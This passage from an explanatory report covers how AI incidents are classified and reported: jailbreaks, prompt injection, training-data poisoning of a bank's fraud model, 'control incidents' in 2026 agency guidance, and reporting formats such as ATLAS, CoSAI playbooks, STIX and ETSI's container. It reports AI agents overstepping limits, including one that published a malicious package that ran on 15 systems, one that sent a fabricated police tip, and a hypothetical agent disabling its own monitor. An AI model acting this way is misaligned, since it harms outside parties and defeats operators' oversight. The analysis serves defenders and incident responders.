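| Jailbreak | Attack by the user, who has obtained the bank's information | Misuse; the user has probably broken the bank's acceptable-use rules |
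| Plain error | Malfunction, but still a loss of confidentiality | Malfunction, and probably not a security incident |

The bank can classify the leaked address as a confidentiality incident now and investigate the cause later, but it can't classify the dangerous instructions until it knows what caused them. A jailbreak that would otherwise be misuse becomes an attack when the answer includes someone else's data, so the technique alone does not determine the category.

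Jailbreaks also raise a counting problem. The US federal definition of an incident includes violations of acceptable-use rules, and most public chatbots have such rules. If a service has a million conversations a day and users jailbreak it in 0.1% of them, the service would have 1,000 incidents a day under a literal reading. The definition doesn't set a threshold of harm, which an operator would need to keep its incident record useful.

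As with a poisoned dataset, the category can differ between the organisations involved. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot, has it write a convincing email that claims to be from a bank, and sends it to the bank's customers. This is misuse to the company that runs the chatbot but ordinary phishing to the bank and its customers, who may never learn that a model wrote the text. Nelson calls the AI system in such a case a "deceiver", as distinct from a victim or target.

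### What is a control incident?

An output has more direct consequences when software acts on it. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so a line of its output may send an email, run a program or move money. Three US agencies introduced the term "control incident", which applies to such agents, in guidance dated 16 October 2026.

The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier documents wrote "artificial intelligence". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September for official communications and other non-statutory documents. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines SI as the technologies covered by the existing statutory definition of AI, so in these documents the term does not mean a system that exceeds human intelligence.

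NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions. Those actions must compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. An occurrence that only created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident is a "near-miss".

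"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. In a footnote, the agencies classify actions caused by prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, and therefore do not consider them the primary cause of a control incident.

They do not argue for this exclusion at length, but it probably reflects their view that a control incident originates in the AI system itself. When an attacker hides instructions in an email, the agent is primarily a target, and the existing definition already covers the attack. The repairs also differ, because a control incident involves no hostile text. After a prompt injection, the operator has to find the hostile text and keep similar text away from the agent, whereas a control incident requires the operator to examine the agent's training, task and limits.

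The exclusion makes the category depend on the cause again. Suppose the bank lets an agent review suspicious payments but forbids it to release any above 1,000 euros, and one night it releases 40 larger ones. This is a cybersecurity incident if a fraudster wrote instructions into the payment references. Otherwise it is a control incident, though it may still count as a cybersecurity incident if an engineer gave the agent the wrong permissions, because the agencies list the exploitation of a misconfiguration among their examples. The payment log shows the same 40 releases in each case. Only the text the agent read beforehand can distinguish these causes, so the bank has to save it.

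Some cases fall between the two definitions. An injected instruction might tell the agent to release one payment, and the agent might then release 39 more that nobody mentioned. The words "primary cause" allow an investigator to treat those 39 as a control incident that followed an attack. Because of the word "intentionally", an action caused by a hidden trigger would count as uninstructed if the model picked up the trigger from training data and nobody planted it. An investigator may need months to determine whether someone planted the trigger.

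NSA's (2026) press release defines a control incident more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". This wording does not exclude prompt injection, and it seems to require a real-world effect, which the joint document does not. For example, an agent that switches off its own monitor inside a sealed test environment has caused a control incident under the joint definition if the action is significant, but this is doubtful under NSA's wording. Organisations that report such events should use the joint definition, which is more precise.

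Neither text sets a threshold for "significant". The agencies leave a shared severity score to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria for now, so two laboratories could classify the same behaviour differently.

### A test case from 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that one model had published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems. The package was on PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the instructions described the environment as an offline simulation. But the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic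 and its evaluation partner.

For the owners of the 15 systems, this is a conventional incident. They installed malicious code from a public source, so they can classify the route as a supply-chain compromise whether a person or a model wrote the package.

Anthropic's side is harder to classify because it is unclear whether the action was uninstructed. If the test called for an attack by any available means, publishing a hostile package was one way to do so, and the operator had in a sense directed it. But the operator wanted an attack on a simulated target, so a rule against attacking real ones was at least implicit, and the definition includes implicit policies. The view that the action was uninstructed is better supported, since the agencies do not excuse an agent's action just because human error made it possible.

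Under that reading, a simple count would group this event with a case in which an agent found its own way out of a closed environment, although the second is stronger evidence of a problem with the agent. An agent told that everything around it is simulated might take exactly the same steps in a properly sealed test, where they would be harmless and expected, so the event reveals more about how the test was built than about the agent. Two extra fields would distinguish the two cases, one recording what the agent was told about the boundary and the other recording whether any technical barrier enforced it.

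Another of Anthropic's incidents falls outside cybersecurity because it did not require any system to lose confidentiality, integrity or availability. TechRadar reports that on 18 July one of the company's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia, and that this went undetected for 72 days. The agencies give unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident, so the tip qualifies as one if nobody directed the model to send it and the action counts as significant.

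### Does the guidance leave out the victims?

The TechRadar article is an opinion piece by the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company. It objects that the guidance addresses organisations that train or evaluate agents, while many of those harmed were doing neither. Four laboratories disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. The author counts over 80 cases in total, but the article does not explain how. The category has no settled threshold yet, as the gap between the two totals illustrates.

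The objection is right about the audience. The agencies write mainly for developers and evaluators of highly capable agents, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy them. CISA focuses in particular on unreleased systems with reduced safeguards, in a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. None of the practices are written for a company that only receives an agent's malicious package.

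According to National Law Review, the guidance does ask laboratories to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the responders of those affected. Compliance is voluntary, however, and an affected company can do little with these provisions until the laboratory has noticed the incident.

Delay is the more serious part of the complaint because logs may be deleted before investigators can examine them. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system. With 90-day retention, investigators would have six days before the first relevant entries disappeared. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Under the same retention period, those companies'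 logs from the day of the breach would be gone.

The article also criticises the guidance on what laboratories should monitor. The guidance lists the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but omits records of identities and permissions, such as the access tokens that let an agent act in another company's system. The affected company often holds these records out of the agent's reach, which makes them valuable evidence. Mitiga has a commercial interest in persuading companies to investigate more, but the point about evidence is valid regardless.

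Excluding prompt injection is a weaker ground for complaint. A company loses the same data whether or not an attacker directed the agent, but it can report the intrusion as a cybersecurity incident in either case, as a TechRadar article recommends. On the first day, the company may know only that an unfamiliar account used a valid token. It can record an intrusion by an unknown actor, keep its logs beyond the usual 90 days, and add the laboratory's case number if a notification arrives.

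## Which attack catalogues and response guides add machine-learning categories?

Several organisations have written attack catalogues and response guides for machine learning, which give security teams more precise terms than "unauthorised modification" or "other". But on the morning of the alert, the bank's staff first have to record that the share of flagged payments fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, before they know why. The attack catalogues are poorly suited to this because their entries describe what an attacker did. Some response guides and threat-intelligence formats come closer to meeting this need.

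### Microsoft's list of failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, puts attacks and accidents into a single list. It describes 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintended ones. The intentional failures include poisoning, and the unintended ones include distributional shift, in which a system can't adapt to conditions that differ from its tests.

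An analyst therefore has to know whether someone acted deliberately before choosing an entry. One of the list's examples shows why this is hard. Researchers added malicious records to a medical dataset for predicting doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. With 8% poisoned records, the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. A hospital would notice the changed doses, but a new mix of patients can also change them.

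The list also only partly covers the bank's other two explanations. A broken data feed resembles "common corruption", an entry for systems that cannot handle distorted inputs, but the entry's examples are tilted, zoomed or noisy images. If the model still judges every payment correctly, holiday spending has no entry because nothing has failed.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also note whether each attack involves breaking the usual technical limits on access. Seven of the 11, including poisoning, do not. Tay's abusers, for example, needed only an ordinary Twitter account. Yet they class poisoning as a loss of integrity, and they define integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. These two judgements are compatible only if permission to send data to a model does not include permission to change it. On that reading, both the bank's fraudsters and Tay's users made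 an unauthorised modification without breaking into anything.

Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft's incident responders use the list to classify machine-learning vulnerabilities after they are discovered. This is sensible because the weakness is known by then. The list is much less useful for an unexplained alarm.

### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE's ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, as ATT&CK does. The July edition of the data, MITRE ATLAS (2026), has 16 tactics, 14 of which link to an ATT&CK tactic, such as "Initial Access". The other two are "AI Model Access", which covers ways to reach a model, and "AI Attack Staging", which covers preparation such as poisoning the target or training a copy of it to practise on.

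Some techniques also link to ATT&CK. "Valid Accounts", which covers the abuse of existing login details, has a link, but the two main poisoning techniques don't. If the bank's fraudsters had used stolen accounts, an analyst could move that part of the case between the catalogues automatically. For the false labels, the analyst would have to choose ATT&CK's more general "Data Manipulation" by hand.

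The links also need maintenance. MITRE split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" tactic in April 2026, but the July edition of ATLAS still uses the old name. A team that combines its counts from both catalogues has to decide where the older entries belong.

ATLAS also includes case studies, such as those on Amazon Q and VirusTotal. Each describes an attack step by step and matches the steps to techniques. This preserves the order of events, which VERIS does not yet capture. Cunningham and Dotter report that the latest phase of work added more than 20 case studies and more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases.

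Monthly releases help defenders keep up with new attacks, but they make older records harder to compare. MITRE created the technique "Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts" on 31 July 2026, so an analyst who tagged a case in June could not have used it. MITRE also renames techniques. AML.T0020 used to be called "Poison Training Data" and is now "Training Data Poisoning". Teams should therefore record the technique's number and the ATLAS version, not only the name.

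Each technique also has a maturity label, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" indicates stronger evidence, and "Realized" means real attackers have used it. Training data poisoning is labelled "Realized", but the label doesn't indicate how often attacks happen, so the bank can't use it to estimate what proportion of its drift alarms are attacks.

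### Poisoning and eroded integrity in ATLAS

The ATLAS entry for training data poisoning covers adding, removing or changing training samples, altering labels, and manipulating "feedback and data-collection processes". The last part describes the bank's fraudsters. It seems to be a recent addition, because D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, still lists the technique under its older name, *Poison Training Data*, with older wording that omits it. The older text concentrates on hidden weaknesses that a trigger activates later, while the current one also includes targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, and poorer performance.

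A second technique, "Poison AI Model", also fits the bank's case because it includes training a model on poisoned data. The bank would use the first tag to record what happened to the labels and the second to record what happened to the model. If one bank uses both tags and another uses only one, their totals will differ even when the attacks are identical.

"Erode AI Model Integrity" covers only attacks in which an adversary uses hostile inputs to degrade a model's performance and so reduce its owner's confidence in it over time. The owner then wastes money on repairs and on doing the work by hand. The entry doesn't fit the bank's fraudsters, because their scheme works only while the bank trusts its model. MITRE D3FEND's *Erode Dataset Integrity* describes a similar attack on data, which also aims to reduce trust and waste the owner's resources. To choose between these entries and poisoning,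 an analyst has to know that there was an attacker and what the attacker wanted.

Another entry, "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data", describes an attacker who floods a system with junk so that analysts waste time on false detections. Criminals could use the same method against a drift monitor, setting off false alarms for several weeks until the bank raised its threshold, and then starting to poison the labels. MITRE rates this technique only as "Feasible", but a bank should still be cautious about raising a threshold just because recent alarms were false.

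Ordinary drift cannot be a technique in MITRE ATLAS, because every technique is something an adversary does. Drift appears instead under a recommended defence, "Validate AI Model", which advises operators to monitor for concept drift and training data drift because they "may indicate data tampering and poisoning". This correctly treats drift as an indicator rather than a type of attack, but the advice is about monitoring and doesn't give analysts a place to record a drift alarm.

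ATLAS therefore fails the test, but it can still help the bank's investigators. They could use its techniques as a list of possible explanations and mark each as supported, ruled out or unexamined. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which published the article by Cunningham and Dotter, is researching a related problem: "ambiguous techniques", or behaviour that can be either harmless or malicious. Its latest work adds minimum requirements for evidence and a way to score confidence. A similar score for ATLAS techniques would let an analyst attach "Training Data Poisoning" to a case at low confidence.

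MITRE D3FEND is designed to show investigators where to look for evidence by connecting attack techniques to the "artifacts" they affect, such as files, accounts and network traffic. It does not yet list any artifacts for training data poisoning, eroded datasets or *Erode AI Model Integrity*. At the bank, useful artifacts would include the feedback labels, the accounts that supplied them and the saved versions of the model.

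### How NIST sorts attacks on AI

NIST's catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attacks on predictive models, such as fraud detectors, into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion alters an input to a trained model, and a privacy attack extracts information about the model or its data. For generative models, the 2025 edition covers supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

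NIST also sorts attacks by the attacker's objective. It counts poisoning as an attack on availability if it makes a model worse for everybody, and as an attack on integrity if it makes the model give particular answers that suit the attacker. In Microsoft's list, Siva Kumar and colleagues put both under integrity, although they compare the general damage to a denial-of-service attack.

The fraudsters targeting the bank want the model to let their own payments through, so theirs is an integrity attack in both schemes. If a competitor submitted random labels to ruin the model, that would be an availability attack in NIST's scheme and an integrity attack in Microsoft's. A bank that uses both documents should record which one each attack category came from.

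Neither of NIST's classifications covers unexplained alarms, because both describe an attack and its purpose. This is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, and becomes a problem only if an organisation copies the classes into its incident form without adding a "cause unknown" option.

### CoSAI's two lists of incident types

CoSAI's response framework is for people who already have an alert, so it should handle uncertainty better. But its two lists of incident types don't match. The executive summary has four groups, with model drift under "Performance & Robustness Failures" and data poisoning under "Security Vulnerabilities". The main text has five groups: data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. It lists poisoning as a data incident and omits drift.

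CoSAI tells responders to sort incidents by the second list, so an analyst who follows these instructions has no incident type for a drift alarm. The nearest entry is data poisoning, which CoSAI defines as deliberate.

The second list also covers problems that aren't attacks. One of its types is "Rogue Agentic AI", and the example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". Another type covers harmless prompts that produce offensive replies. Unexplained drift would fit with these, so there is no obvious reason to exclude it.

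CoSAI also has responders confirm that they have a security incident, then classify it and identify the affected components, before they estimate the impact and assign a priority. At the bank, confirmation could take several days, so it would be better to set a priority first.

### The telemetry CoSAI asks for

Telemetry is the data that a system records about its own operation. CoSAI recommends ten types for AI systems, including logs of model use, prompt injection checks, agents' tool calls and changes to deployed models. Another type is drift detection, which CoSAI describes as a way to find changes that suggest "adversarial manipulation or operational risk". The framework's announcement also lists "unexpected model drift" as an anomaly that teams should monitor (CoSAI, 2025).

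Another of the ten types, "AI Incident Finding", passes the test. It records "confirmed or suspected incidents", so the bank can open a finding on the first morning without deciding what caused the drift. The finding could include the time, the model version and the drift measurement, all of which CoSAI wants operators to log. The description has no status for suspicions that turn out to be harmless, so the bank would have to add one to keep its old holiday alarms from staying on record as suspected attacks.

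CoSAI's detailed logging list suits chatbots better than fraud detectors because CoSAI deliberately limits its response plan to language models, systems that retrieve documents for them, and agents. The list includes the text of each prompt, the number of tokens and the documents a system retrieved. It omits what the bank needs most, the source of each training label and the version of the dataset, though CoSAI does ask operators elsewhere to track user inputs that enter the training data. A bank can adapt the plan for a fraud detector but would need to add fields.

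### The poisoning playbook, step by step

CoSAI advises organisations to maintain playbooks for drift, but none of its six sample playbooks is for drift. The closest is "Detect AI Training Data Poisoning", which seems well suited to the bank because it lists finance among its intended sectors and checks a training file instead of a conversation.

CoSAI wrote the samples in CACAO, a standard format for playbooks that both people and software can follow. The poisoning playbook has four steps.

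| Step | What happens | Result in the bank case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The playbook begins, with no particular trigger | The staff have to decide for themselves whether a drift alarm is enough reason to start |
| Scan training data | A program looks for shifts in the data and unusual labels | Holiday spending and false feedback could both produce a warning |
| Validate poisoning indicators | An analyst compares the results with known poisoning patterns, reviews the scores and judges how likely poisoning is | The analyst needs account records as well, because a false answer looks the same as an honest one |
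| End | The playbook stops | Nobody has recorded a conclusion or chosen a category |

The playbook therefore ends where classification should begin, because its steps are the same whether the analyst finds poisoning, finds a harmless cause or can't tell. It has no triage criteria, containment steps or recovery procedures, although CoSAI says in its announcement that every playbook includes them. However, CoSAI labels it a "detection" playbook, and CACAO allows one playbook to start another, so a bank could use it as the first part of a longer procedure.

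The scan can also miss coordinated false labels because the playbook applies its anomaly threshold of 0.85 to each data point separately. Suppose the fraudsters submit 400 false labels, and each scores 0.30 because it resembles an ordinary customer's answer. None would exceed the threshold, while an honest customer who buys a boat might score 0.90 and be flagged. The false labels stand out only as a group, when an analyst sees that they came from linked accounts.

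Two other CoSAI samples show what the poisoning playbook could include. In the one for prompt injection, a team that has detected an injection contains the attack, alerts the security operations centre and records the incident. If the team has not detected one, the playbook ends without a record. At the bank, a cleared alarm would therefore leave no record, and analysts could not later calculate how many alarms had been false.

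The playbook for memory injection covers attacks that plant false information in an agent's stored notes. If a note looks suspicious, the team suspends the agent's session before investigating. This order would suit the bank, which can hold back suspect labels before it knows whether they are false. But even if the analysis shows that the note was harmless, the playbook still has the team delete or relabel it and record an incident.

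A bank can fix this with CACAO's existing "switch" step, which sends a case down one of several paths. The bank could add the step after the analyst's review, with the outcomes "poisoning", "harmless cause" and "undetermined", each leading to a step that records it. An undetermined case could then return to monitoring, with the suspect labels held back, until the bank has independently checked a sample of payments.

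### What would an indicator of compromise be for a model?

An indicator of compromise for a model might be a fingerprint of a malicious file, or a pattern in the weights or training data that matches a known attack. Krawczyk and colleagues examine how a defender could compare a suspect model or dataset with a collection of known bad ones.

The simplest comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so a match with a known malicious file is strong evidence that a file is malicious. But changing a single byte produces a completely different hash, so the absence of a match is hardly any evidence that a file is safe. One malicious Hugging Face repository in the review has separate hashes for its PyTorch file and its Pickle file, two common model formats.

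Researchers have borrowed similarity hashes from malware analysis to find modified copies of files. These hashes remain similar when a file changes only a little. One method, TLSH, creates a short digest of each file and scores how alike two digests are. Fuzzy hashing also looks for partial matches, and combining several methods can find more of the modified files.

Deep hashing compares models by their features instead of the bytes in their files. A program first extracts features such as a model's weights, its structure or the way it divides text into tokens. For a dataset, it can extract embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content. A neural network then turns these features into a short binary code, and similar models should receive similar codes. The program compares two codes by counting the positions where they differ, called the Hamming distance.

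For example, the codes 10110100 and 10110110 differ in one position, so their distance is 1. The codes 10110100 and 01001011 differ in all eight, so their distance is 8. A defender might treat any model within a distance of 1 from a known malicious model as suspicious. Real codes would be much longer.

However, a harmless model can resemble a malicious one. If a criminal and an honest company both further train the same public model, the two results may have very similar codes because they share an origin, and the company's model would look suspicious. A small attack on a dataset causes the reverse problem. If somebody adds 250 poisoned documents to a collection of a million, they make up only about 0.025% of it, so the poisoned collection would look almost identical to the clean one.

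False matches would also be common on a large model-sharing site. If 100 of a site's million models were malicious, a search that found all 100 but also flagged 1% of the others would produce about 10,000 false matches. Krawczyk and colleagues do not report error rates for these methods on malicious models, so their proposal is best seen as a research plan.

Network addresses are easier to share but can be weak evidence. The review includes four addresses connected with an investigation of nine malicious models from one Hugging Face user. Only two of the addresses have dates for earlier attacks. For one, the latest attack was in December 2019, and somebody else may have taken over the address since.

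None of these methods would have identified the bank's poisoned model, which most closely resembles the version the bank trained the week before. But other banks might recognise the fraudsters' accounts or devices, so the bank needs a way to share information that it cannot yet explain.

### Can a sharing format carry a suspicion?

STIX is a standard format for exchanging threat information between security programs. CoSAI supports its use for sharing AI incidents, and ATLAS data is available in STIX 2.1, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. Many security teams also use MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, hosts a machine-readable list of ATLAS techniques for MISP. This list still has the entry "Create Proxy ML Model", which MITRE has renamed "Create Proxy AI Model",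 so teams that exchange cases should check that they have the same edition.

These lists make it easier to share a technique's name, but they don't solve the bank's problem. If the bank labels its alarm "Training Data Poisoning", other banks will read the alarm as a report of an attack.

STIX is more flexible than the ATLAS labels. It separates observed data from indicators, and its suggested indicator types include "anomalous activity" and "unknown", so the bank could share the accounts and network addresses behind the suspect training labels without claiming that an attack occurred. STIX has standard fields for accounts and addresses but not for a model's drift or a training label, so the bank and its partners would have to agree on an extension to share those.

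Sharing information with other banks could make a weak suspicion much stronger. If the same device had confirmed suspicious payments as legitimate at five banks, an honest customer's misunderstanding would be an unlikely explanation. But the bank would be sharing information about customers who may be innocent. CoSAI notes that the extra work of anonymising threat information to meet privacy rules discourages many companies from sharing it. Anonymising the data too thoroughly would also remove the details other banks need to find a match.

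A record should ideally hold several possible causes. Krawczyk and colleagues describe a scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which lets annotators of AI incidents name a technical cause, such as concept drift, state how confident they are in it, and attach the text that supports their choice. The scheme is meant for short and incomplete accounts of past failures, but it would also suit a live investigation. On the first morning, the bank could enter holiday spending, false feedback and a broken feed as possible causes, all at low confidence. If the frozen model then flagged 2.0% of the same payments, the analyst could raise the confidence in false feedback, lower it for the other two, and attach the comparison result.

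## Which records have been proposed for reporting, and do people fill them in alike?

After an investigation, a security team may have to describe the case to a regulator, a supplier or a public database. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several formats for reporting AI incidents. Anyone who counts the reports has to assume that different people would describe the same case similarly, but there is little evidence that they would. The formats also disagree on whether a case must involve an attacker, and the bank's staff can't tell from a drift alarm whether one was involved.

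### Separate records for a weakness and an incident

The taxonomy by Bieringer and colleagues is the only one of these formats written specifically for AI security. Its definition of an incident builds on one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD counts an event if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Bieringer and colleagues also require an effect on the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Their definition therefore excludes some cases that the OECD's covers, such as a criminal using a face-swapping tool to trick a man into sending money, because the tool worked normally.

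The two records are linked. The vulnerability record describes the model, its intended use, the attack it is open to, and its supply chain (the origin of its data, weights and code). The incident record describes what happened and what harm followed. The table shows how the bank might fill in some of the fields after confirming that linked accounts had submitted false labels.

| Record and field | Possible entry |
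|---|---|
| Vulnerability: source of the data | Past payments, plus customers' answers that nobody checks |
| Vulnerability: attack | Data poisoning |
| Incident: lifecycle stage | Operation and monitoring, or design and development |
| Incident: access | Every customer could label their own payments; only staff could change the model directly |
| Incident: attacker's intent | Yes; linked accounts vouched for payments that merchants had reported as fraud |
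| Incident: security impact | Integrity, because the model gave wrong results |
| Incident: resulting harm | Financial loss |
| Incident: generalisation | Other banks that retrain on unchecked feedback may have the same weakness |

The access field is especially useful for this case because an analyst can write that every customer could add labels to the training data, without first deciding whether a false answer counts as an "unauthorised modification".

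The lifecycle field is more likely to cause disagreement. The analyst enters which of seven stages, from inception to retirement, the model was in when the incident occurred. The fraudsters acted while the model was in operation, but their labels took effect when the bank retrained it, which is development work, so two analysts who agree on the facts could enter different stages.

The date can be an interval or an estimate, but the bank has only one date field for the tampering, the retraining and the missed frauds. A reporter can also link to similar cases in other databases.

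Early readers found the scheme bureaucratic because it includes information that a reporter may not have or may not want to share. Bieringer and colleagues reply that an organisation can use a subset of the fields, but they leave open which should be mandatory. If one bank omits the source of its data and another omits access, nobody can compare the two reports on either point. The taxonomy does not yet cover AI agents, systems with several models, or the use of AI to attack others. Its developers are collecting feedback from another 20 experts to extend it to agents.

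### When intent decides whether a case belongs

Bieringer and colleagues don't mention an attacker in their definition, but they recommend recording malicious intent to confirm that a case is an AI security incident. They also describe unethical uses of AI as fundamentally different because no attacker is present.

The definition and the test of intent conflict in one of their sample answers for the intent field. A user did not know that a system's training had left out a certain disease, and the system gave a wrong output. The form treats a wrong result as damage to integrity, so this case would meet the definition if the error injured a patient, but it would fail the test of intent because nobody had targeted the system. The bank's broken data feed presents the same problem. If wrong units cause the model to miss frauds and customers lose money, one analyst could include the case under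 the definition and another could exclude it because there was no attacker.

When a drift alarm is unexplained, the bank can only record the intent as "not known". The free-text field allows this, but the taxonomy has no rule for whether such a case belongs in the collection. Accepting every alarm would fill the collection mostly with false alarms, while requiring proof of intent would exclude any attack the bank could not prove.

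Because the incident records require harm, they also exclude failed attacks. If the bank finds the false labels before it retrains the model, it can report only a vulnerability.

The intent field could offer "yes", "no" and "not known" and record the date of each answer, and the collection could count cases marked "not known" separately. The bank could then report its alarm on the first morning and update the entry once it had confirmed the false labels.

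### Three coders and five incidents

Bieringer and colleagues began with twelve calls of 30 to 60 minutes in mid-2024. They asked specialists in AI red teaming (testing systems by attacking them), the security industry, AI governance and market oversight what they wanted from a reporting scheme. Half suggested recording the attacker's intent, and a quarter suggested existing security measures. The method relies on a finding from usability research that a small sample brings up all the necessary concepts. Such interviews are a reasonable way to find missing fields, but they can't show whether two people would fill in those fields alike.

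Two of the authors then coded 16 incidents, and they used the experience to change questions, sections and explanations. Afterwards, three authors tagged five incidents from existing databases with the improved version. The coders could choose their own tags, so the team measured agreement with the Jaccard index:

J = (number of tags both coders used) / (number of different tags used by either coder)

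The index is 1 if two coders use exactly the same tags and 0 if they have none in common. Suppose two coders each give the bank's case six tags. Five of the tags match, but one coder's sixth tag is "financial loss" and the other's is "damage to reputation". Together they used seven different tags, so the index is 5/7, or about 0.71.

That is also the mean for the five incidents, whose values ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. Bieringer and colleagues consider this good agreement. The coders differed most over harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third, and the team concludes that the field needs guidelines. The coders also differed over whether an incident could affect other systems, and the team knows of no established method for deciding this.

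The index gives every tag the same weight, which matters when one field decides whether a case counts. Suppose two coders each use ten tags and agree on nine, but for the tenth one writes "attack" and the other "no attacker". The index is 9/11, or about 0.82, which is higher than any of the five published results, although the coders disagree on the field that decides whether the case counts.

The sample is also very small. If coders would disagree about intent in one case out of five, there is about a 33% chance (0.8^5) that a set of five incidents would contain no such disagreement. The coders had helped to write the taxonomy and knew what each field was for, unlike an analyst who first opens the form in the middle of an incident. The incidents came from databases, so somebody had already written an account of what went wrong. The test gives some evidence that people with a shared background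 find the same topics in a finished account, but it doesn't estimate how often two banks would give the same answer about a live alarm.

Bieringer and colleagues also tried ChatGPT on cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection. Its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55. Two coders who used seven tags each and had five in common would score close to that, because they would share five of the nine different tags used. The team concludes that language models should only support human coders. They don't say which version of ChatGPT they used, so the figure may not apply to newer models.

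### ETSI's common container

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published two parts of a formal standard in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets up a directory rather than an incident form. A directory entry needs only a version number, a type of resource, a name, an address and a contact. The resource may be a database of incidents, a technical specification or another directory, and anyone can keep a copy on their own server. While preparing the standard, the committee found a basic difference between the information people need for "AI safety" and for "AI security".

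The incident form itself is in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), which calls it the "common container". It has 30 fields, and eight are mandatory:

- the version of the format
- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- a link to supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

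None of these requires the reporter to say whether anyone attacked the system. The options for how the system relates to the incident include direct cause, contributing factor, human error, and "overreliance and intentional misuse", which covers both an employee who trusts a model too much and a criminal who abuses it.

An optional field named "intentionality" is described as covering an incident linked to an AI system "in an unintended or wrongful way". A tick could therefore mean an accident or an attack, and a reader would have to check the accompanying free text to find out which. Two more optional fields, one for a link to the training data and one for a link to the model, each have a yes/no flag and free text. There is no field for the type of attack.

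At the bank, an analyst could tick the training-data flag and write that linked accounts had submitted false labels. The analyst would tick the same flag if a broken feed had put amounts in the wrong units and the bank had retrained on them. To count poisoning attacks, someone would have to read every description and recognise that "false feedback", "label manipulation" and "poisoned data" can all refer to the same thing.

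The container suits the bank's first morning better than the stricter definition by Bieringer and colleagues does. One of its severity values is "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm, and a fraud model that may have stopped catching fraud probably fits. The analyst would still have to enter how the AI system relates to the incident. The specification's text allows free-form content in this field, so the analyst could write "unknown". But the machine-readable version in the annex allows only the six fixed values, so software that enforced it strictly would reject that answer.

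That annex has other errors. Commas are missing between several values, and the yes/no fields use a form that the JSON format doesn't permit, so a program could not load the schema as printed. The severity list includes "incident" twice and omits "disaster", which the OECD list has. Each developer will have to repair these errors, and if they repair them differently, two organisations could follow the same standard and still be unable to exchange records.

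Both published parts list a planned part 3, the "Security Container", where the missing details about attacks would naturally go. Part 3 does not appear to be out yet. In June 2026, the responsible committee's web page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, listed parts 1 and 2 among its standards but not part 3.

Bieringer and colleagues write that their taxonomy has "already served as the scientific basis for an established industry standard". But ETSI credits the OECD and other sources for the common container and does not list the taxonomy in its references. Bieringer and colleagues also say that ETSI chose their proposal in late 2025 as the basis for a security information exchange standard, which seems to be part 3. If so, the standard that uses their fields has not been published, and publishing it won't by itself show that analysts can use the fields consistently.

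### The OECD list and the ISO draft

ETSI's common container consists of a version number and 29 criteria from *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a report for the OECD by Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025). They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its AI Incidents Monitor, its portal on product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others they considered essential. Seven of the 29 are mandatory.

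None of the four sources is a cybersecurity scheme, which helps explain the lack of detail about attacks. The selection also cut the technical content more than the rest. It reduced the candidate criteria for basic information, such as title and date, from fourteen to nine, but those for data and inputs from ten to one, the checkbox for a link to the training data.

This was a sensible choice for the intended readers. Perset and colleagues want policymakers in different countries to be able to compare harms, and a labour ministry doesn't need to know which accounts supplied a bank's labels. They also write that some authorities may need additional guidelines to obtain information about causes from people with privileged access. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, addressed the same gap in January 2025, when it proposed its own components for incident reports and recommended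 an independent agency to uncover facts that a reporter may be unable to see at the time. In the bank's case, an outside investigator could ask other banks about the suspicious accounts.

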